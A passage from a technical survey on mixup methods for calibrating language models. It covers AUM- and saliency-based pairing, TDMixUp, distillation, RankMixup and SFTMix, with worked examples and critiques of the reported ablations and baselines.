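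If the model becomes underconfident on held-out texts after the off-manifold term is added, the term's radius is probably too small or its weight too high. If confidence is fine on familiar text but stays high on the left-out classes, the radius may be too large or the weight too low. A rising NBAUCC is a warning sign when ECE also rises and AUROC stays the same, because the model is becoming less confident about everything without getting better at separating familiar text from unfamiliar. Confidence may also fall on texts with harmless typos, because the off-manifold term can't distinguish them in advance from texts that should get a uniform output.

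## Choosing which examples to mix: training dynamics and saliency

Kong and colleagues pick each text's partner at random, as most kinds of mixup do. Random pairing often joins two texts that the model already classifies correctly with near certainty, and training on a mixture of them may help little. Several researchers have therefore paired examples that the model learns easily with ones it learns slowly or not at all. They judge difficulty by training dynamics, the changes in the model's output on each training example from one pass through the data to the next.

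Park and Caragea (2022), in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, give an intuitive argument for mixing easy and hard examples. Easy examples help training converge, hard ones carry most of the new information, and mixing them should align the model's confidence with the difficulty of the text.

### Area under the margin

Park and Caragea measure difficulty by the area under the margin (AUM), which Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, devised to find wrong labels in image datasets. The margin at epoch t is the logit of the example's gold label (the label in the dataset) minus the largest other logit, and AUM is its average over T epochs:

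AUM = (1/T) Σₜ (z_gold − largest other z)

Here are made-up logits for one pair of sentences in natural language inference, where the gold label is "neutral":

| Epoch | Entailment | Neutral (gold) | Contradiction | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.1 |

The AUM is (−0.5 + 0.6 + 2.1)/3 = 0.73. After the first epoch the model scored the wrong class above the gold label, and the gold label's margin rose only gradually. An easy pair might have margins of 2.9, 4.6 and 5.4, for an AUM of 4.3.

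When Park and Caragea fine-tuned BERT on SNLI, the median AUM was 3.5. With three classes, a margin of 3.5 gives the gold label a probability of 94% to 97%. So the lower half contains many texts that the model classifies correctly and confidently, and these are "hard" only relative to the upper half.

### Mixing by AUM and saliency

The method runs in two stages:

1. Fine-tune an ordinary model for up to three epochs, record the logits of every training example and calculate its AUM.
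2. Split the training set at the median AUM.
3. In a second training run, calculate each example's log loss and its saliency vector, which holds the absolute gradient of that loss with respect to each logit.
4. In the other half, find the example whose saliency vector has the highest cosine similarity to this one, and the example whose vector has the lowest.
5. Mix the example's sentence vector and label with those of each partner, drawing λ from Beta(0.4, 0.4).
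6. Add up the three losses with weights of 0.8 for the real example and 0.1 for each mixture.

If the three losses are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90, the weighted total is 0.16 + 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.31. The pseudocode doesn't reset the model between the two runs, so anyone reimplementing the method has to decide whether to start the second run from the pretrained weights.

Park and Caragea expect the most similar partner to help on familiar text, because the mixture resembles the training data. They expect the most dissimilar partner to help on out-of-domain text. They tested three tasks, each with a familiar and an out-of-domain test set: natural language inference (SNLI and MNLI), paraphrase detection (QQP, which consists of question pairs from Quora, and TwitterPPDB), and choosing the most plausible of four sentence continuations (SWAG and HellaSWAG).

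Mixing easy with hard examples may not match a model's confidence to their difficulty. Suppose a two-class model has a linear final layer. The logits of an easy example differ by 6 in favour of its label, and those of a hard example from the other class differ by 1 in favour of its own. An even mixture of the two has a difference of (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5, but the loss on its 50/50 label is lowest at a difference of zero. Training can reduce the difference by making the model less confident about the easy example and more confident about the hard one. The mixed label depends only on λ and the two gold labels, so it contains no information about difficulty, and in this case training on it pushes the two confidences closer together.

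### The saliency vector as printed

The gradient of the log loss with respect to a logit has a simple form:

∂loss/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

The gradient for each class is the predicted probability minus the label. On the paraphrase task, which has two classes, a text with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a label of (1, 0) has gradients of −0.1 and 0.1, so its saliency vector is (0.1, 0.1). A text with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the same label has the vector (0.4, 0.4). Probabilities and labels both sum to one, so the gradients sum to zero, and with two classes their absolute values are always equal. All saliency vectors therefore point in the same direction, so every cosine similarity is 1 and all candidates tie for both most similar and most dissimilar. Label smoothing doesn't break the tie, because smoothed labels also sum to one.

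With three classes the similarities differ, but they depend only on which classes the model confuses. Suppose the candidates for text A are B, C and D, with probabilities in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction:

| Text | Gold label | Probabilities | Saliency vector | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.05 | – |
| B | Neutral | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.98 |
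| C | Contradiction | 0.05, 0.35, 0.60 | 0.05, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.58 |
| D | Entailment | 0.90, 0.01, 0.09 | 0.10, 0.01, 0.09 | 0.70 |

B is the most similar to A because the model is uncertain between entailment and neutral on both. The comparison doesn't directly use the content of the texts, so A could be about football and B about cooking. D is less similar even though it has the same label as A. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so a text with an error of 1% can perfectly match one with an error of 60%.

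Matching texts by confusion could still be useful for natural language inference. Mixing A and B gives a label split between entailment and neutral, and the model's predictions for both texts are already split between those classes. On SWAG, however, a class is only a position in the list of four options. Two texts count as similar if the model's predictions for both are split between, say, the first and third options, which is meaningless if the options are in arbitrary order.

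The code that produced the results may not follow the printed formula. The paper doesn't link to any code, and the repository that Park and Caragea published implements their other mixup method, TDMixUp. Checking how the original code calculates saliency would show whether this analysis applies to the published results. Anyone reimplementing the method can test whether it applies to their own version by printing the cosine similarities for one batch of two-class data.

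It is also unclear where the program searches for partners. In the formula, the search covers the entire other half, which would require up-to-date logits for every text in it at each step. Searching only the current batch would require far less computation, but with batches of 16 (the size used for BERT) it would leave only about eight candidates.

### Ablations

An ablation removes one part of a method to find out what it contributes. Park and Caragea ran four. Without AUM, they split the data at random. Without saliency, they picked partners at random from the opposite AUM half. In the other two, they left out one of the partners. All values are ECE in points, and the last column is the average over the six test sets after temperature scaling. For BERT:

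| Version | SNLI | QQP | SWAG | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG | Average, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.85 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 5.37 | 4.26 | 1.9 |
| No AUM | 2.74 | 4.43 | 2.15 | 7.74 | 9.08 | 11.45 | 2.0 |
| No saliency | 2.34 | 5.97 | 4.19 | 9.51 | 6.03 | 7.91 | 4.1 |
| No dissimilar partner | 0.60 | 1.51 | 4.33 | 4.91 | 8.33 | 12.60 | 2.7 |
| No similar partner | 3.76 | 2.88 | 5.58 | 8.38 | 7.67 | 18.91 | 3.6 |

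And for RoBERTa:

| Version | SNLI | QQP | SWAG | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG | Average, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.28 | 2.18 | 1.12 | 1.37 | 3.96 | 1.86 | 1.5 |
| No AUM | 5.18 | 3.59 | 2.31 | 11.29 | 8.09 | 12.46 | 2.6 |
| No saliency | 2.91 | 0.98 | 1.41 | 4.80 | 6.92 | 6.82 | 2.9 |
| No dissimilar partner | 2.01 | 2.98 | 2.52 | 6.69 | 5.17 | 11.39 | 3.2 |
| No similar partner | 2.69 | 5.14 | 3.10 | 2.01 | 10.43 | 7.87 | 4.2 |

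Before temperature scaling, removing one part of the method raised ECE in 45 of 48 comparisons. The three exceptions were all on familiar text. Leaving out the dissimilar partner lowered BERT's ECE from 1.85 to 0.60 points on SNLI and from 1.70 to 1.51 on QQP, and leaving out saliency lowered RoBERTa's from 2.18 to 0.98 on QQP. On SNLI, BERT's ECE was still lower without the dissimilar partner after temperature scaling (0.76 versus 1.05). Someone who expects only familiar text might therefore do better without the dissimilar partner, although removing it more than doubled BERT's ECE on MNLI.

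Park and Caragea's results only partly support the separate roles they expected for the two partners. Removing the dissimilar partner always hurt out-of-domain calibration, as they predicted. The similar partner was expected to help on in-domain text, but removing it also hurt out-of-domain calibration, raising BERT's ECE on HellaSWAG to 18.91 points.

AUM matters less after temperature scaling, especially with BERT. The full method's average ECE with BERT was then 1.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the version that split examples at random instead of by AUM. With RoBERTa, a gap of about a point remained. Removing saliency still made a clear difference with both models.

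If every candidate on QQP ties under the printed formula, choosing partners by saliency should be no better than choosing them at random. Yet without saliency, BERT's ECE on QQP rose from 1.70 to 5.97 points. After temperature scaling it was still 4.94, compared with 0.97 for an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. The program may calculate saliency differently from the formula, or the difference may come from how it handles ties. If it always takes the first candidate, many texts share a partner, which differs from random pairing but has nothing to do with saliency.

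The comparison has two further problems. The full method's BERT scores come from the version with label smoothing, so the ablations isolate the effect of one part only if the other rows also used label smoothing. There is also no run that keeps the 0.8/0.1/0.1 weights but drops both AUM and saliency and picks partners at random. Such a run would test whether the weights alone account for some of the method's advantage over ordinary mixup. They might, because 80% of the loss comes from real texts, which limits how far soft labels can lower confidence.

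### Pairing by data maps

In the same year, *A Data Cartography based MixUp for Pre-trained Language Models* (Park and Caragea, 2022) proposed TDMixUp, a simpler method with no saliency step. It uses data maps, introduced earlier by Swayamdipta and colleagues, which place each training example by the mean and standard deviation of its gold-label probability across epochs. The data-map papers call the mean "confidence" and the standard deviation "variability".

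In the AUM example above, the gold label's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.61 and then 0.88, so its average is 0.61 and its variability is 0.22. Examples with high variability are "ambiguous", those with a high average and low variability are "easy to learn", and those whose probability stays low throughout are "hard to learn" and may be mislabelled.

TDMixUp takes the easiest third and the most ambiguous third of the training set, then removes easy texts whose AUM is suspiciously low, which leaves about 57% of the original data. It mixes the sentence vector of an easy text with that of an ambiguous one, and also trains on the unmixed texts from both groups. SFTMix later applied a related idea to instruction tuning.

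The paper compares TDMixUp with random pairing and finds a lower ECE on all six test sets. But the random version used the unfiltered two thirds, as the commands that Park and Caragea published with the code confirm, so this comparison changes the pairing and the filtering at once. Another version in the paper keeps the easy–ambiguous pairs without the filter, which makes it possible to separate the two. The last column gives a model trained on the ambiguous third alone with no mixing at all:

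| Test set | Random pairs | Easy–ambiguous pairs | Same pairs, filtered | Ambiguous third, no mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.70 | 2.39 | 1.22 | 0.74 |
| QQP | 3.06 | 1.89 | 1.53 | 1.71 |
| SWAG | 4.51 | 4.21 | 2.16 | 1.84 |
| MNLI | 6.89 | 5.84 | 2.91 | 10.73 |
| TwitterPPDB | 6.53 | 6.48 | 6.08 | 6.01 |
| HellaSWAG | 15.87 | 10.54 | 9.45 | 8.40 |

Pairing easy with ambiguous texts clearly helped on QQP, MNLI and HellaSWAG, made little difference on SWAG and TwitterPPDB, and hurt on SNLI. Filtering contributed more than pairing on four of the six test sets.

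Training on the ambiguous third without mixup gave a lower ECE than the complete method on four test sets. It was less accurate, by 0.6 points on SNLI, 2.9 on QQP and 3.7 on SWAG, and it did badly on MNLI. Training only on the easy third gave a higher ECE, at 16.2 points on SNLI and 36.9 on QQP. Which texts a model trains on can therefore matter more for calibration than whether it mixes them. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2023) cites related work by Teney and colleagues, which attributes much of the benefit of selective mixup under distribution shift to the change in which examples the model sees.

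The baselines also call for caution because they differ between papers. For ordinary hidden-state mixup with BERT, Park and Caragea report an ECE of 3.02 points on QQP and 1.51 on SNLI in the TDMixUp paper, but 8.55 and 3.17 in the saliency paper. Both papers use the same data splits and average five runs, so the differences probably come from settings. They are larger than many of the improvements that either paper reports for its own method. The main comparisons for TDMixUp also leave out temperature scaling.

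### Mixup in distillation

In knowledge distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns as well as from the labels. The student's loss is

a · (log loss on the gold label) + (1 − a) · (divergence from the teacher's output)

where a is between 0 and 1. The teacher's output is a soft label for a real text, and unlike a mixup label it can be softer for a difficult text than for a clear one. Hosseini and Caragea (2022), in *Calibrating Student Models for Emotion-related Tasks*, trained a teacher with mixtures of easy and ambiguous texts, then trained a student of the same architecture without any mixup. They kept all the original texts in the teacher's training set, including the hard-to-learn ones.

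They tested BERT and RoBERTa on emotion, sentiment and empathy detection. These are RoBERTa's results on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, and on Meld, which contains dialogue from the television series *Friends* and serves as out-of-domain text:

| Model | GoEmotions accuracy | GoEmotions ECE | Meld accuracy | Meld ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.3% | 4.15 | 42.2% | 5.52 |
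| Easy–ambiguous mixup, no student | 70.6% | 1.57 | 48.3% | 2.20 |
| Student, ordinary teacher | 68.7% | 1.78 | 42.6% | 5.34 |
| Student, random-mixup teacher | 68.6% | 1.85 | 42.2% | 5.62 |
| Student, easy–ambiguous teacher | 72.6% | 1.30 | 50.0% | 2.03 |

Distillation from an ordinary teacher lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of two models and six test sets. In every combination, the student's ECE was slightly higher than with the ordinary teacher when the teacher was trained with random mixup, and lower when it was trained with easy–ambiguous mixup. This is the most consistent evidence for informed pairing on text.

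Much of the improvement may come from accuracy, however. The student's accuracy on Meld rose by 7.4 points with the easy–ambiguous teacher, and higher accuracy narrows an overconfident model's gap between confidence and accuracy even if its confidence stays the same. The gains are also surprisingly large for a change of mixing partner, since TDMixUp raised accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on its three familiar test sets. Hosseini and Caragea report temperature scaling only in combination with label smoothing, which raised ECE on every familiar test set for ordinary fine-tuned models. This combination is too weak a baseline to show whether informed mixup adds anything to temperature scaling alone.

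### Setting the ratio by distance

Another approach keeps random pairs and adjusts how strongly to mix each one. Bouniot and colleagues argue that the further apart two examples lie, the more likely their mixture is to deserve a label that belongs to neither. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they mixed only pairs closer than the median distance or only pairs further apart. The closer pairs gave better calibration. But restricting the pairs also reduces the variety of the mixtures, so their method mixes every pair and draws λ from Beta(τ, τ), with a different τ for each:

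τ = τ_max · exp(−(d − 1) / (2s²))

Here d is the squared distance between the two examples' embeddings, divided by the batch average, and s controls how quickly mixing weakens with distance. With their usual settings of τ_max = 1 and s = 0.25, a pair at the average distance (d = 1) has τ = 1, and the larger mixing weight averages 75%. At d = 0.8, τ is 4.95 and the larger weight averages 62%. At d = 1.2, τ is 0.20 and the larger weight averages 90%, so most mixtures are nearly copies of one example.

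This seems to contradict the search for the most dissimilar partner, but Park and Caragea compare texts by their saliency vectors, not their positions in the embedding space. Two texts can be far apart in that space and still have identical saliency vectors.

### Ranking confidences

Because mixed labels can be wrong, Noh, Park and colleagues (2023), in *RankMixup*, avoid them altogether and assume only that a model should be less confident about a mixture than about the original. Their simpler version trains on real images with hard labels and adds a penalty:

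penalty = max(0, confidence on the mixture − confidence on the original + m)

The margin m sets how large the difference should be. A fuller version creates several mixtures of the same image and penalises the model when their confidences aren't in the same order as their mixing ratios.

The penalty as printed can't work as intended with the published margins. Two confidences can differ by at most 1, so with m = 2, the value used for CIFAR-10, the penalty never reaches zero. Raising m further shouldn't affect training, yet Noh and colleagues found that raising it from 2 to 5 increased ECE from 1.0 to 13.1 points. The code may compare logits instead of probabilities, which is worth checking before reimplementing the method.

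Bouniot and colleagues tested both methods on a ResNet-101 image network. These are the ECE values after temperature scaling:

| Dataset | No mixup | Mixup | RankMixup | Distance-based ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 1.47 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 2.12 | 1.11 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.62 | 1.93 | 1.48 | 1.06 |

Networks trained with the distance-based ratio were better calibrated than a temperature-scaled ordinary network on all three datasets, though by no more than 0.7 points. Ordinary mixup rarely outperforms that baseline. RankMixup did better than the ordinary network only on Tiny-ImageNet. Noh and colleagues had obtained a much better result for RankMixup on CIFAR-100 with the same type of network, a calibration error of 1.10 points versus 2.63 without mixup, so its advantage may depend on the training set-up.

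Neither paper tests its method on text: Bouniot and colleagues used images, tabular data and time series, and Noh and colleagues used only images. Both ideas could carry over to sentence vectors. Ranking is especially attractive for text because it relies on weaker assumptions. For example, RankMixup would not train the model to treat TreeMix's sentence about the love story as 30% positive. It would still train the model to be less confident on that sentence than on the original review, which may be wrong if the sentence is plainly negative.

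### The cost of an extra run

Recording logits takes almost no extra computation, but producing them takes a complete training run, so the saliency method needs about twice the computation of ordinary fine-tuning, or more if it has to encode additional texts to find partners. TDMixUp needs a run on all the data for the data map, a run on the easy third for the AUM filter, and a final run on about 57% of the data. Together, these runs process about 1.9 times as many real texts as ordinary fine-tuning, plus the mixtures. Distillation with informed mixup takes three runs: one for the data map, one for the teacher and one for the student. The distance-based ratio requires no earlier run, but in Bouniot and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, each epoch took 28 seconds, compared with 17 for ordinary mixup and 78 for RankMixup.

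An additional run on a few thousand texts takes little computation. The more important comparison is with other uses of that computation, such as testing another value of α or training a second model for an ensemble, though the ensemble would require running two models in deployment.

### Noisy labels

A wrong label also produces a low AUM. If the dataset labels a bird as a dog, the other bird images push the network toward "bird", and the margin for "dog" stays negative for most of training. The low-AUM half in the saliency method therefore contains most of the label errors along with the hard and ambiguous texts, and the method has no step for removing the errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong and all of these texts fall in the lower half, one in five of the texts that can be paired with an easy text is mislabelled.

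The search for a dissimilar partner could make this worse. Suppose an easy text has the gold label "entailment" and the saliency vector (0.04, 0.03, 0.01). A neutral pair mislabelled as a contradiction, to which the model correctly assigns a 97% probability of "neutral", might have the vector (0.01, 0.97, 0.98). Its similarity to the easy text is 0.56, close to the minimum of 0.5 for three classes. A genuinely ambiguous contradiction with the vector (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has a similarity of 0.70, so the search would pick the mislabelled pair instead.

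Pleiss and colleagues find such errors by first moving a random sample of the training examples to an invented class. Every label in this sample is wrong, so its AUM values show how mislabelled examples behave. The method then flags any other example whose AUM is below the sample's 99th percentile. A second round uses a different sample so that it can check the examples moved in the first. Each round stops training about halfway, before the network has memorised the wrong labels, so the two rounds together take about as much compute as one normal run.

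When 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were replaced at random, an ordinary network had a test error of 43.3%. Removing the flagged images lowered it to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% of a network trained only on the correct labels. The method assigns N/(c + 1) of the N examples to the invented class, where c is the number of real classes. That is about 1% of a dataset with 100 classes but a third of one with two classes, so about 48 of 143 texts would have to be deliberately mislabeled.

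Experiments on text suggest that not everything the filter flags should be deleted. Park and Caragea applied a version of this procedure to the easy and ambiguous thirds separately, tuning the percentile for each task. Filtering the easy third improved accuracy and ECE on every test set, although ECE remained high. Filtering the ambiguous third raised ECE from 0.74 to 7.09 points on SNLI, from 1.71 to 6.36 on QQP and from 1.84 to 7.55 on SWAG. The filter probably removed difficult but correctly labelled texts, leaving fewer examples that would lower the model's confidence.

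Even in the easy third, some flagged labels may be right. One of Park and Caragea's examples of an error pairs a sentence about two competing wrestlers with one about two women shopping in a boutique. The pair is labelled a contradiction, but they would call it neutral. Under SNLI's rules, however, both sentences are treated as captions of the same photo, so "contradiction" is correct.

*Improving Spoken Language Identification with Map-Mix* (2023) applies easy–ambiguous mixup to speech and drops all hard-to-learn examples as likely errors. For text, it is safer to read the examples with the lowest AUM, correct the labels that are clearly wrong and keep the rest. If there are too many to read, one can filter the easy group automatically and leave the ambiguous group alone.

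The held-out texts need the same check. If a two-class model is right on 90% of them but a random tenth of their labels are wrong, it will appear to be right on only 82%. A temperature fitted to those labels would make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

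## Using mixup when the model generates text

The methods described so far train a classifier, which picks one label from a short list. A generative model writes its answer one token at a time and picks each token from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 entries, so mixup has to combine two sequences of labels. "Confidence" can also mean confidence in a token, confidence in a whole answer, or a number that the model writes out.

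### A label at every token

Instruction tuning uses pairs of an instruction and a written response. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) describes instruction tuning as a classification problem at every token of the response, with one class for each entry in the vocabulary. The input is the instruction and the response so far, and the label is the next token. A 200-token response supplies 200 hard labels.

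Lower confidence can make generated text worse even when it wouldn't change a classifier's prediction. A classifier whose confidence falls from 99% to 97% still predicts the same class, but a generative model often samples from its probabilities. If it gives a total probability of 2% to unsuitable tokens at each step, the chance of sampling at least one of them in a 20-token answer is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Because models sample this way, *Full-ECE* (2024) measures calibration over the whole vocabulary instead of only the most likely token.

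Temperature scaling has the same side effect, because a T above 1 makes sampled text more random. It leaves the text unchanged if the model always picks the most likely token, or if T is used only to calculate confidence.

### Kinds of confidence

The most direct way to measure calibration in generated text is to use the probability of each token. A model can be well calibrated by this measure and still be badly calibrated on answers. In a test by Lin and colleagues, a LoRA-tuned model had a token-level ECE of about 1.5 points on Wikipedia text but an ECE of 26.1 points on ARC-Challenge's multiple-choice questions. The tasks differ, but token-level ECE can also hide errors on the few tokens that decide whether an answer is right, because many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict.

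The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the response gets longer. Twenty tokens at 95% each give only 36%. Researchers therefore often average the log probabilities, although the average still depends on wording as well as correctness. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) shows that fine-tuning can change this average so that the worse of two outputs gets the higher score, even though the quality of neither has changed. For the older models BART and Flan-T5, the paper attributes up to 99.9% of one type of ranking error to such score changes.

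Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. One can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, or calculate a score for each candidate answer and rescale the scores to sum to one, as Huang and colleagues did in their multilingual study. Both methods give an ordinary confidence, so ECE works as before. Calibration still depends on the prompt format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that adding the chat template, the markers that separate a user's turns from the model's, raised ECE by 2.7 points on top of the increase from instruction tuning.

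For open-ended questions, one can measure a model's confidence by sampling many answers, grouping those that mean the same and taking the largest group's share of the total. If 60 of 100 answers are "Paris" and 40 are "It's Paris", the confidence is 100%, although neither wording accounts for more than 60%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that models without instruction tuning are well calibrated in this sense, even though they are trained only to predict tokens.

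A user can also ask the model how sure it is. Huang and colleagues caution that little is known about whether this stated confidence reflects the model's own probabilities. Mixing token labels doesn't directly train the stated confidence, so any effect on it would need a separate test.

### How SFTMix works

*SFTMix* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the main attempt to apply mixup to instruction tuning. A revised version appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. Like the methods based on AUM, SFTMix uses an earlier training run to decide which examples to pair.

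Its measure of difficulty is perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token. A response whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.41, and a perfectly predicted response has a perplexity of 1. SFTMix averages the perplexity of each response over C checkpoints saved during training and reverses the sign:

confidence = −(1/C) Σ perplexity at checkpoint c

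If the perplexities at three checkpoints are 2.0, 1.6 and 1.4, the confidence is −1.67. This score only ranks training examples. It isn't a probability, so one can't compare it with accuracy.

The method then works as follows:

1. Split the dataset into a confident and an unconfident half.
2. Start training the target model, with equal numbers from each half in every batch, and pair them at random.
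3. For each pair, draw λ from Beta(0.5, 0.5).
4. At each position n, mix the two last-layer states and the two token labels in the same ratio, and stop at the end of the shorter response.
5. Pass the mixed states through the output layer, calculate the log loss on the mixed labels and add it to the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.2.

In symbols, with h for the state that predicts token n and y for that token's label:

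h̃ₙ = λhₙ(confident) + (1 − λ)hₙ(unconfident)

ỹₙ = λyₙ(confident) + (1 − λ)yₙ(unconfident)

total loss = ordinary loss + 0.2 · mixup loss

*The Art of Mixology* points out that mixup is difficult to use in text generation because each prediction depends on the text before it. SFTMix avoids this difficulty by mixing after the last layer. The two responses run through the network separately, so no mixed state becomes part of the context for a later token.

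### One token position

Suppose the confident response corrects a sentence and the unconfident one names a shop, and treat each word as a token:

- "The corrected sentence is she does **not** like fish"
- "A good name for the shop **is** Brightcart"

The seventh tokens are "not" and "is". With λ = 0.7, the mixed label is 70% "not" and 30% "is". These are made-up logits for a vocabulary of three words:

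| Next word | Logit in confident response | Logit in unconfident response | Mixed logit | Mixed probability | Mixed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 6 | 0 | 4.2 | 95.5% | 70% |
| is | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.6% | 30% |
| would | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.9% | 0% |

Without mixing, the model assigns a probability of 99.5% to "not" in the confident response and 66.5% to "is" in the unconfident one. The ordinary losses are 0.005 and 0.408. The mixup loss of 1.13 adds 0.23 after weighting, for a total of 0.64.

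The gradient of the mixup loss lowers the logit of "not" and raises that of "is". This brings the two confidences closer together, as mixing an easy example with a hard one does in a classifier. The ordinary loss pushes both confidences toward 100%, so the mixup term mainly slows the growth of confidence where it is already high.

The mixture is hard to interpret. *Enhancing Cross-lingual Prompting with Dual Prompt Augmentation* (2022) rejects mixing the state of an ordinary word with that of a mask token, the blank that a model like BERT fills in, because the two do different jobs. SFTMix avoids this problem because every state it mixes is used to predict the next token. But it pairs words by position. If the seventh word is "not" in one answer and "is" in an unrelated one, the target could be 70% "not" and 30% "is", and sharing a position is no reason to expect that split in real text.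 Adding "Sure" to the start of the first answer would shift its words by one place and change every pair.

The pairing of tokens is therefore close to random. Over many batches, the second token in the label will be a common word more often than a rare one, so the labels act somewhat like label smoothing that favours frequent tokens. Mixup also mixes the states, which ordinary label smoothing doesn't do, and comparing the two methods would show whether this adds anything. The effect is also uneven along a response, because when a 300-token answer is mixed with a 30-token one, only the first 30 tokens of the longer answer are mixed.

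### What SFTMix improved

Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions, both with SFTMix and with ordinary training. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, SFTMix raised the score from 4.36 to 4.58, and from 4.35 to 4.57 when training used LoRA. They also collected 200 human judgments comparing the two models' answers to 80 instructions. The judges preferred SFTMix in 42.5% of the comparisons and ordinary training in 26.5%, and the rest were ties. On four medical question-answering benchmarks, SFTMix raised average accuracy by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Mistral-7B.

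Some of the gain on MT-Bench may come from tuning, because Xiao and colleagues chose the mixing strength α and the loss weight by scores on the benchmarks they report. On UltraChat, a larger set of conversations, whether mixup helped depended on α. Ordinary training scored 5.60 on MT-Bench. SFTMix scored 5.81 with α at 0.2 or 0.5, but only 5.36 at 0.1 and 5.39 at 1. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop at both ends to mixtures that lie too far from either example. This could be right for α = 1, but at 0.1 most mixtures are almost copies of one example.

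The evidence for pairing by confidence is also indirect. Mixing high-quality with low-quality responses instead lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.54 to 5.45. The two groups had similar confidence, so this resembles random pairing, but it used different training data. Random pairs from the original dataset would be a better control.

A smaller model can do the extra training run that produces the confidence scores. With scores from Gemma-2B, the Llama model still reached 4.56.

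### Why a narrower spread isn't calibration

Xiao and colleagues don't report ECE in the main text or the appendices. Their closest result is that SFTMix reduced the standard deviation of the confidence scores by 7%. The worked example shows how this can happen.

Narrowing the range of a model's confidences can improve or worsen its calibration, depending on how often the model is right. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly. If it reports confidences of 90% and 50%, it is perfectly calibrated, and narrowing them to 80% and 60% would raise its ECE from 0 to 10 percentage points. If it instead reports 100% and 40%, moving each confidence 10 points toward the middle would make it perfectly calibrated.

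Low confidence is also appropriate for many of these examples. Of the 50 Alpaca examples with the lowest scores, 56% were requests for creative content, such as a name for a website. Such requests have many good answers, so no single answer should have a high probability. The other 44% were noisy or unanswered, and a model shouldn't become more confident about those either.

The medical benchmarks would have allowed a proper test. Their questions have fixed answer options, so the same models could have given a confidence for each answer.

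### ECE after mixup with LoRA

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, measured ECE after mixup on generative models. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters with LoRA on science questions, and took confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. They also included the variant by Wang and colleagues that recovers hard labels from two mixtures, which its inventors had tested only on images. The values are ECE in points, averaged over three runs:

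| Model | Questions | Ordinary | Mixup | Hard-label variant | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ARC-Challenge | 17.24 | 10.53 | 6.52 | 15.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | ARC-Easy | 6.54 | 6.16 | 5.87 | 3.83 |
| Llama-3-8B | SciQ | 6.42 | 5.84 | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 17.36 | 12.76 | 7.87 | 14.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | 6.75 | 6.07 | 5.80 | 3.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SciQ | 5.83 | 4.52 | 4.55 | 1.79 |
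| Qwen3-8B | ARC-Challenge | 8.10 | 4.41 | 3.71 | 3.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | ARC-Easy | 2.41 | 1.33 | 1.56 | 3.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | SciQ | 3.64 | 2.91 | 2.61 | 2.75 |

Mixup lowered ECE in all nine cases, but label smoothing lowered it more in six of them. The hard-label variant did better than ordinary mixup in seven. On ARC-Challenge, ordinary mixup reduced the accuracy of the two Llama models by 1.7 and 1.3 points, while the hard-label variant left Llama-3-8B's accuracy unchanged.

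Xie and colleagues left out temperature scaling, even though ARC-Challenge comes with 299 validation questions. At 81% accuracy, the model would get more than 50 of these wrong, which is enough errors to fit temperature scaling's single parameter. Mixup removed about 40% of Llama-3-8B's calibration error on this dataset. In Lin and colleagues' experiment on the same questions, temperature scaling removed more than 80% of Llama-2-7B's. The models differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to expect mixup to outperform temperature scaling on the same model.

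These models answer with a single letter, so the experiment is closer to classification than to writing. No one seems to have published a measurement of calibration on free-form answers after mixup or a similar regularization of the embeddings. Deng and colleagues' LM-mixup doesn't fill this gap, because it rewrites training texts without soft labels.

### Current alternatives

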